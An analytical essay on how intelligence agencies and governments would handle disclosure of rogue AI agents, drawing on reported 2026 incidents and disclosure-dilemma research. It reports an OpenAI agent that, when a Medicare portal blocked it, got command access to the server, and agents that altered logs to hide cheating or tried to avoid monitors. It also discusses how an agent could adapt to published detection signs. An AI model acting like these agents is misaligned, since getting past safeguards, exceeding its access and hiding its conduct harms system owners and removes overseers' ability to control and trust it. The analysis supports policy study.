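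The November breach is the one case in which intelligence agencies plainly knew first. It affected the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. WSOC-TV (2026) relays press reports that hackers had entered a system analysts use for open-source material, probably with Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released for defensive work. The newspapers got the story from unnamed officials. An ODNI official commented only afterwards, telling CNN that no classified systems or critical capabilities had been disrupted. The agencies had an obvious reason to avoid publicity about their own security, so the case is only a rough guide to how they would treat a rogue agent attacking someone else.

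Some experts object to calling any of these agents rogue. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told a House committee in December that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. Both are right that people remain responsible, but an agent can be rogue even if its developer's carelessness let it loose. The objection is also weaker in the Medicare case, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything.

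### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that researchers use for aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

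The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, it began to review billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI waited four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

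The remaining details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

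Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Services Australia then told the cyber centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's equivalent of the NSA, about the breach. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of it that weekend, complained to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, and announced the breach in New York on 23 September.

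OpenAI took 84 of the 97 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the other 13 to tell the public. OpenAI has since become faster. Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitored models in training in real time and had alerted New South Wales to a more recent hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

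The first official account also needed correcting. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites looked "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, and that some of the data was not public.

### Why Australia published

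The tabled messages are the best evidence of a motive. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The company had publicly promised to be open about its review, so the government could not count on controlling the timing. An agency that held the only evidence of a rogue AI agent would not have to worry about someone else announcing it first.

Australia also lost very little intelligence by publishing. The government had learned of the breach from an email, and as far as anyone knows, ASD had no secret source to lose. The flaw was in an old system whose data the government planned to move elsewhere.

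The announcement also helped Albanese's policy. He was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued for tighter control of AI, and his government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027 and national standards. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* points out the coincidence, but it is weaker evidence of a political motive than it seems. Albanese had heard about the breach only a few days earlier, so any prompt announcement would have come in the same week as his speeches.

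Blame probably also mattered, though nobody has said so. Albanese could present the breach as an American company's failure and say that OpenAI had taken "way too long". His own government's unread inbox and nine-day relay got much less attention until November. A government whose own AI agent had escaped, or whose intelligence service had watched an escaped agent for months, would find it harder to announce.

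### Whether Australian agencies had already seen it

Nothing public suggests that ASD knew about the breach before Services Australia told it on 15 September. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese later spoke of dozens of other cases around the world, but he had not known of them when he made his announcement.

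The tabled documents cannot show whether ASD knew, because they would not include its classified reports. ASD's behaviour is better evidence. Its cyber centre is responsible for protecting government systems, and it could have quietly told Services Australia to close the security hole without explaining how it knew. Instead, Services Australia spent several days working out whether there was a hole. Either ASD knew nothing, which is much more likely, or it left a government server open for three months to protect a source.

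### What the pattern supports

The developer or tester found the agent in three of the five rogue AI cases in the table, a victim found it in one, and an outside research lab found it in one. Governments made two of the announcements, one of them through a research institute describing its own tests. No intelligence agency found or announced any of the five cases.

Developers did well because they had the records. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. An intelligence agency watching from outside could not easily review the activity of AI agents running on those companies' models on that scale.

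But developers can find only the agents whose records they hold, so they can't find agents that run freely downloadable models on stolen machines. If an agent comes from a foreign state's laboratory, the people with the records might not publish them. An intelligence agency would be most likely to see the agent first in these two cases, and the incidents of 2026 are poor evidence about them.

The list is also a better guide to who published an incident than to who knew about it. Authorities knew of the 2025 espionage campaign before Anthropic announced it. A company could announce something that an agency had told it in confidence. OpenAI's account of how it found the Medicare breach makes a secret tip unlikely in that case, but outsiders would usually have trouble ruling one out.

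Most incidents may never appear on any list. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents that its agents caused, and the public knows the names of only a few. According to Common Dreams, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure comes from unnamed sources and seems to include events as minor as an agent trying to avoid a monitor. Even so, affected organisations have often said nothing, perhaps because they fear embarrassment or lawsuits. An intelligence agency would have those reasons for silence and several more, including the need to protect secret sources.

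### What intelligence officials said in public

Intelligence officials talked about AI agents several times in 2026 without reporting that they had seen a rogue one themselves. At a Pentagon intelligence conference in August, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, Edacheril Mathew, said that future large cyberattacks might increasingly come from autonomous agents instead of people. ExecutiveGov reported that he cited the incidents at three AI companies as evidence. He added that about 600 organisations connect to the top-secret network that the agencies share, so one badly controlled AI system could affect them all.

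Even if Mathew had known of a classified sighting, he could not have mentioned it at an open conference and would naturally have cited the companies' cases instead. His remarks are therefore consistent with an agency having seen nothing or a great deal.

In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned publicly that frontier models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article, cites the warning to argue that Congress had neglected the agencies. Because the warning was a forecast, the allies could issue it without revealing anything they had seen a model do.

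Officials were more specific in November, when they denied a rumour that rogue AI had caused a run of outages that stopped American air travel and interrupted some banking services. The top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. After talking to experts at the NSA, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, Senator Mark Warner, the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought instead that teams were breaking things as they hurried to patch flaws found by AI, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026).

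Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds gave a different account that week, listing "rogue AI disrupting banking services" among recent incidents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They were writing to Jay Clayton as chair of the White House Super Intelligence Task Force. Warner's account deserves more weight because he had spoken to the NSA and to a bank that had suffered an outage, but it was still secondhand.

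### What senators and the Brennan Center asked for

On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Its senior Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents there had been because many might never become public. An intelligence agency might help to solve that problem, but none of the witnesses named in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) or in press accounts was an intelligence official. They came from research organisations, a law school and an industrial security company.

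Most of the proposals at the hearing were aimed at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted Congress to require companies to disclose incident logs through third parties. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as a developer's employees. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos came closest to asking something of the government, calling for updated laws on sharing cyber information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

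Other legislators made similar demands. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters with a total of 51 signatures, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. In late September, three House members gave five AI companies until 2 October to supply a full inventory of their models' attempts to get into outside systems. Warner proposed a law that would make companies disclose AI-related risks. Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton, the head of the intelligence community, but they asked for better defensive tools and security standards for AI agents. Nobody appears to have publicly asked the intelligence agencies for an inventory of the rogue AI agents they had seen.

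The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, came closer to asking about the agencies' own conduct. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to evaluate systemic failures as a step toward meaningful regulation. A week later, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argued that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors", a phrase broad enough to include their use by an intelligence agency. The center separately analyzed the classified testing that President Trump ordered in June. Because the order divides the job between the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the center asked who in government would be responsible for it. It wanted Congress to set testing standards and a clear line of accountability.

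These proposals would help with agents that a company or an agency is running, but would do less about an agent that the NSA saw on someone else's network. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the most general complaint in its June testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (Guariglia, 2026). It objected that government secrecy keeps lawmakers and the public from knowing when generative AI models make mistakes.

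### How much to infer from silence

Nobody outside the agencies knows whether any of them has clearly observed rogue AI. Their silence is evidence about this, and a simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much.

Suppose that, before considering an agency's silence, someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it holds a clear sighting. Suppose also that an agency with a sighting would stay silent 80 percent of the time. An agency without one has nothing to disclose, so it is always silent.

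In 1,000 situations like this, the agency would have a sighting in 100 and keep quiet about it in 80 of those. It would also be quiet in the 900 where it had seen nothing. The agency would therefore be holding a sighting in 80 of the 980 silent cases, or about 8.2 percent. Its silence lowers the estimate from 10 percent by less than two percentage points.

Now suppose the agency would stay silent about only 20 percent of its sightings. There are 920 silent cases, and the agency has a sighting in 20 of them, or about 2.2 percent. In general, if *p* is the starting chance of a sighting and *s* is the chance of silence given a sighting, the chance of a sighting given silence is *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

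| Starting chance of a sighting | After silence, if the agency would hide it 80% of the time | After silence, if the agency would hide it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 16.7% |

In this calculation, silence never raises the estimate that an agency has evidence of rogue AI, because an agency that has seen nothing is always at least as likely to stay silent as one that has seen something. It is therefore a mistake to take official silence as a sign of a cover-up. But if agencies usually keep such evidence secret, silence lowers the estimate only slightly. Someone who started at 50 percent would still be at 44, and a sceptic who started at 2 percent would hardly move, so the two would disagree almost as much as before.

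The fall from 10 to 2.2 percent is large, but relying on it requires good reason to believe that agencies normally disclose sightings. The rules give reason to doubt that, since they protect the source by default and no law requires a public report. Leaks make complete silence less likely. The November breach apparently reached the newspapers soon after its discovery, but people at three agencies knew about it, and far fewer would know about secret access to a single hosting firm.

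The chance of silence also depends on the kind of sighting, which a single figure doesn't show. Suppose the starting 10 percent consists of a 5 percent chance of a sighting that endangers many people, which the agency would hide 20 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of a quiet one like the thirty servers, which it would hide 90 percent of the time. If the agency says nothing, the chance of a dangerous sighting falls to about 1 percent, but the chance of a quiet one falls only to 4.7 percent. Silence is therefore fairly good evidence against a sighting that agencies would feel obliged to announce, but very poor evidence against one they could comfortably keep watching.

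Recent silence is even weaker evidence that agencies have seen no rogue AI. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public, although nobody had a secret source to protect. An agency that saw a rogue agent in October 2026 and intended to publish could easily still have been silent in December.

A specific denial can tell the public more, as when officials said cyberattacks had not caused the November outages. But if agencies denied every false rumour about rogue AI, refusing to comment on a later rumour would look like confirmation. They can avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny anything, including rumours they know to be false.

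## When an agency would disclose: the choice applied to four cases

How much we can infer from official silence depends on how often an agency would hide a sighting of rogue AI, and nobody has a record of such choices. But political scientists have studied similar choices that governments faced about secret nuclear programmes, war crimes and covert fighting, and their work suggests a simple rule for predicting what an agency would do. The prediction depends heavily on who built the AI.

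### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) examines governments that have secret evidence of someone breaking an international rule. Publishing the evidence can bring "incrimination benefits", such as sanctions that end the violation. It can also bring "adaptation costs", because people who read it may change their behaviour in ways that hurt the government. The government faces a dilemma only if publishing would bring both, since it stays silent when it has nothing to gain from exposing the violation and can publish when it has nothing to lose.

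Targets that adapt to a disclosure can destroy evidence as well as sources. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serb leaders were able to return, destroy the graves and scatter the remains. According to documents that Carnegie and Carson quote, the CIA's director circulated an internal study after the Cuban missile crisis which concluded that publicity had impaired American intelligence collection. An internal study is better evidence of a loss than a public complaint, though the CIA was still assessing harm to its own work. Disclosure doesn't always cause such losses, because a target that already knows about the surveillance, or would give up too much by avoiding it, will not change its behavior much.

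Carnegie and Carson think the compromise of publishing a conclusion without the details that expose its source usually fails. Other governments often need those details in order to act, and they have little reason to believe an unsupported claim from a government with a stake in the outcome. This objection applies fully to a claim that nobody controls an AI agent. It is much weaker for technical warnings, because a company that receives a list of file names can search its own machines without trusting the NSA.

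Carnegie and Carson's preferred solution is an international body that receives a government's evidence in secret, has its own experts check it, and publishes only their conclusion. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential evidence. The United States, which had long resisted sharing intelligence with the tribunal, then supplied material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Politics also contributed, since NATO was bombing Yugoslavia when he was indicted in May 1999.

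*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) provides statistical evidence that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, when it got better at protecting secrets. The paper also found fewer suspected nuclear facilities after this change. However, the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s too, so the effect of secrecy alone is hard to isolate.

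An international vault has two weaknesses. The first is that governments choose what to put in it. Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the 2020 book, notes that American intelligence led the IAEA to look harder at Iran than at Pakistan, an American ally. The second is that leaks can damage the reputation of the body that runs the vault. After someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press in 2012, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned that careless handling of outside intelligence would seriously compromise the IAEA's credibility.

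No international body appears to do this for rogue AI. If one did, the agency inside the hosting firm could submit its records of the thirty servers, and another government might recognise the same files. But the firm's own government might be a member and learn about the agency's intrusion. The body would also have to work quickly, because the agent rented its servers in five days, whereas nuclear facilities take years to build.

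### Keeping a rival's secret

A government may hide someone else's violation even when disclosing it wouldn't endanger its sources. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, model this choice with three states. The first discovers that the second has broken a rule, and decides whether to tell the third. Publicity helps if it makes the violator stop. If the violator won't stop, a third state that learns of the violation may feel threatened and break the rule too, or conclude that the rule is weaker than it thought. The first state therefore does best to hide a violation that it can't reverse and that would lead others to break the rule.

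They tested this on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes that were active after 1967. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, American officials expected the programme to continue and neighbours to respond to it. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a weapon, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed that September to keep it secret. Brazil was just as unlikely to give up its programme, but Argentina seemed unlikely to build a bomb in response, so the United States did not hide what it knew.

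All 13 cases fit the model, though Carnegie and Carson accept that several explanations could each account for the Pakistan case. The sample is small, and they had to infer what officials expected from American documents. They also count private briefings to other governments as publicity, so most people may never have known about a programme that the United States "publicised".

Rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets during a war. In the early 1950s, American intelligence found that Soviet pilots were fighting United Nations aircraft over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. Both governments kept this secret, and the American documents came out about half a century later. Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that leaders stay silent about a rival's covert operation to keep a limited war limited. Publicity would have strengthened Americans who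 wanted to attack the Soviet Union, and might have led Moscow to misread Washington's intentions.

Carson's evidence includes archives on the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In his review, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy (2019) praises the archival work but points out that the book has little on cyberspace, non-state groups, or how often outsiders now expose covert operations. All three gaps matter for rogue AI. Washington and Moscow could keep the pilots secret because few other people could prove they were there, whereas a security company might find an AI agent on a customer's computer the same week the NSA does.

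### Concealing or revealing a capability

An agency's method of detecting a rogue AI agent is a capability, and publicizing the detection may reveal it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest asking how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it. If it is unique and easy to counter, the government should keep it secret.

In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The Reagan administration published intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Green and Long think publishing them made sense because the interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures. They contrast this with CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command systems.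 The United States kept it secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly cheaply. The evidence for this example is less secure because it comes from East German intelligence sources.

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019) tested both factors on Cold War efforts to track Soviet missile submarines and found that the factors helped explain what the United States revealed. The same case shows that exposure can damage an intelligence capability. The United States tracked the submarines very successfully in the 1960s, but a spy ring told the Soviets, and the United States took years to regain even part of that ability.

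Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a government doesn't have to choose between concealing and revealing, because it can show what it is able to do while hiding the technical details. That is good advice for an agency with evidence of a rogue AI, which could announce that it had found one without explaining how.

### A simple rule

The rule is a fuller version of the intelligence gain/loss assessment. Disclosure is worthwhile for society if

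*aW* > *qS* + *O*

*W* is the harm that a warning would prevent if people acted on it, and *a* is the chance that they would. *S* is the value of the source, and *q* is how much disclosure raises the chance of losing it. *O* is the value of continuing to watch the agent, which a warning would end.

An agency weighs disclosure differently, because it bears the whole loss of a source while most of the benefit goes to people outside the agency. If it gets credit for only a share *k* of the benefit, it will disclose only if *kaW* > *qS* + *O*.

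The table uses invented numbers, with *W* at 100, *S* at 60, *O* at 5 and *k* at one half. The full release includes the details that expose the source, and the partial release leaves most of them out.

| Release | Chance that people act (*a*) | Added chance of losing the source (*q*) | Net result for society | Net result for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30 − 29 = +1 | 15 − 29 = −14 |
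| Partial | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 − 11 = +9 | 10 − 11 = −1 |

The agency stays silent in this example, although either release would be better for society. It is close to choosing the partial release, and would if it got credit for slightly more than 55 percent of the benefit. The full release would be worthwhile for the agency only if that share were almost 97 percent. A president who wants the information out can raise the agency's share by rewarding disclosure, as Biden in effect did before the invasion of Ukraine.

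The result also depends on how much harm is at stake. If only *W* changes, the best choices are as follows.

| Harm a warning could prevent (*W*) | Best for society | Best for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 55 | Silence | Silence |
| 55 to 110 | Partial release | Silence |
| 110 to 180 | Partial release | Partial release |
| 180 to 360 | Full release | Partial release |
| Above 360 | Full release | Full release |

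On these numbers, the agency and the public want the same thing when the danger is very small or very large. They disagree about moderate dangers, and about how much detail to release when the danger is serious. An AI agent that has rented thirty servers and harmed nobody could easily fall in the range where the agency should disclose the evidence but wouldn't.

The partial release looks good partly because the example assumes that removing details lowers the chance of action only from 0.3 to 0.2. If Carnegie and Carson are right about how little such releases persuade people, the chance might fall to 0.1, and the partial release would then lose 1 even for society. The value of a partial release therefore depends heavily on whether readers can check the warning for themselves.

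The rule leaves out some reasons for silence. An agency that had missed earlier signs would be embarrassed to disclose. Disclosure could also cause panic, with companies disconnecting useful systems that the agent was never going to reach, and a false alarm would make people less likely to act on the next warning. The rule also leaves out a reason to disclose, which is the scandal that could follow if the public learned that an agency had watched an agent for months and said nothing. These effects are no easier to measure than the ones in the formula, but the rule is still useful for working out which facts would change an agency's mind.

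### An agent from a domestic company

If an American agency traced an escaped agent to an American company, it would probably tell the company privately and let the company make any announcement. The company can cut off the agent's access to its model, so a private call might achieve more than a public warning. Suppose the call has a 60 percent chance of preventing the harm and a 10 percent chance of exposing the source. With the other numbers unchanged, society gains 49 and the agency gains 19.

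The public might then hear nothing from the agency. Once the company had stopped the agent, officials would see little benefit in publicity, and some would want to protect a company whose models they use. The company might publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but OpenAI also took 84 days to tell anyone in Australia about the Medicare breach.

The FBI's delay in releasing the Kaseya key is the best reason to doubt that the agency would disclose the evidence promptly. Officials who wanted to investigate the company, or to study how its agent behaved in the wild, could find similar reasons to wait.

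A public warning would become much more likely if the company could not stop the agent. That could happen if the agent had stolen a copy of its own model and was running it on machines elsewhere, in which case officials couldn't phone everyone who needed to act.

### An agent from a rival's laboratory

If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent that stayed on Chinese networks, American agencies would probably keep the sighting from the public. Their evidence might come from a person inside the laboratory or from access to its computers, and either could be worth far more than the source in the example. If *S* were 200 instead of 60, even the partial release would leave society worse off by 5 and the agency by 15.

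Publicity could also make other governments behave more dangerously. News that an agent had escaped from China's best laboratory would reveal how advanced the laboratory was, and the United States and others might cut safety tests to catch up. This resembles the American fear that Israel's neighbours would want nuclear weapons of their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems likely to dominate them or get out of control. Announcing the escape could therefore increase pressure to attack the laboratory while its staff were trying to get the agent back.

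But Hendrycks and his co-authors also argue that one state's loss of control endangers every other state. This gives Washington a reason to warn Beijing privately, perhaps through the new channel for AI incidents, if Chinese officials seemed unaware. A warning would put the source at risk, so American officials might wait until they saw signs that the agent was about to spread abroad.

Politics is the main reason this prediction could be wrong. News of an escaped Chinese AI agent would support the White House's case for staying ahead in AI. The White House would get much of the benefit of disclosure directly, so it might overrule an agency that wanted to protect its source.

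Independent evidence from a victim outside China would probably reverse the decision. If the agent broke into a Japanese bank that kept good logs, American officials could cite those logs without revealing their access to the laboratory, so they would have much less to lose by publishing.

### The agency's own tool

An agency that lost control of its own hacking agent would almost certainly not admit to owning it. Doing so would expose the operation, and studying the agent would help the target fix the flaws it exploited. The government might still publish technical advice for victims without saying where the agent came from, as it did with Stuxnet.

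A good argument for admitting more is that no other observer could give defenders such useful information. The agency would know exactly what it had built, what the agent was trying to do and perhaps how to shut it down. The secret may also come out anyway, but Stuxnet suggests that exposure alone probably wouldn't make the agency confess.

The danger of war might lead an agency to disclose. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan's armed forces announced on 10 March that an object from India had crossed the border, and on 11 March India admitted a "technical malfunction". Because both countries have nuclear weapons, India had a strong interest in convincing Pakistan that the launch was an accident, and it could hardly deny owning the missile. An American AI agent that strayed into the computers of Russia's nuclear forces would create a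 similar danger. The United States would then have good reason to tell Russia that it had lost control of the agent and how to stop it. It would probably do this privately, because an AI agent, unlike a missile, leaves no wreckage that could make the incident public.

### An agent of unknown origin

The thirty servers fall into this case. The agency would most likely keep watching them for weeks, share its report with a few cleared officials and allies, and tell the public nothing. It doesn't know whether the agent is rogue, whom the agent threatens or who could stop it, and all its evidence comes from one secret point of access.

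Doubt about whether the agent is rogue makes a warning less valuable. At even odds, the expected benefit of the partial release falls from 20 to 10, while the cost stays at 11. Society now loses 1 from the release, not counting any damage from a false alarm. The agency loses 6 because it gets credit for only half of the benefit.

However, the rule treats disclosure as a single decision, but waiting becomes more dangerous as an AI agent copies itself. Officials who understood this might warn early despite their doubts. They would also have less to fear politically, since an agent of unknown origin embarrasses no particular company or government. But nobody outside the agency would press them to decide.

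A second observer could change this quickly. If a security company found the same files on a customer's machine, the agency would be more confident that the agent was real and could cite the company's discovery without exposing its own source. Suppose the chance of a rogue agent rose to 90 percent and the added risk to the source fell to 2 percent. Society would then gain about 12 from the partial release and the agency would gain about 3. The agency might then contribute to a public advisory within weeks. It could also break its silence if it had evidence that the agent was about to endanger patients at a particular hospital, but it would probably only warn that hospital privately.

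### What the agent or its imitators would learn

In Carnegie and Carson's examples, the people who adapt are generals, smugglers or nuclear scientists. An AI agent with web access could find a public advisory about itself and change whatever had exposed it. It might do this within minutes, while many companies would take days to read the advisory. Nobody knows whether a rogue agent would look for such warnings, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already interfered with logs to hide their cheating.

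Green and Long ask how easily an adversary can respond, and here the answer depends on which signs the agency publishes. An agent can rename its files or rent servers at a different hour with almost no effort, so those signs may stop working soon after publication. An agent that can't run its own model would have more trouble doing without an AI provider, so a provider could look for its pattern of requests even after the agent knew about the search. Publishing that pattern would also reveal less about the agency's access, because the provider can see the pattern too.

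Deception is riskier. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false information about how the technology worked. An agency could similarly mislead an AI agent by publishing a false account of how the agency had found it. But hospitals and power companies would also read that account and waste time looking for the wrong signs.

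The safest order is to stop the AI agent first and publish afterwards. The AI provider could close the account and hosting firms could preserve copies of the servers as evidence before the intelligence agency described what it had seen. This works only if a few organisations can reach every copy of the agent. If they can't, keeping the warning secret protects the search for the remaining copies but leaves other victims unprepared.

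Even if the agency published its report after the shutdown, criminals could copy the agent's method of replacing suspended servers or avoid the mistakes that led to its discovery. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate a related risk, that revealing a secret military technology helps it to spread. One more report may add little danger, since security companies already publish detailed accounts of criminal agents. AI companies could also train later models on the report, and those models could then learn how an agency caught an earlier one. That is a reason to publish the signs an agent would struggle to change and to give the others only to the organisations that have to search for it.
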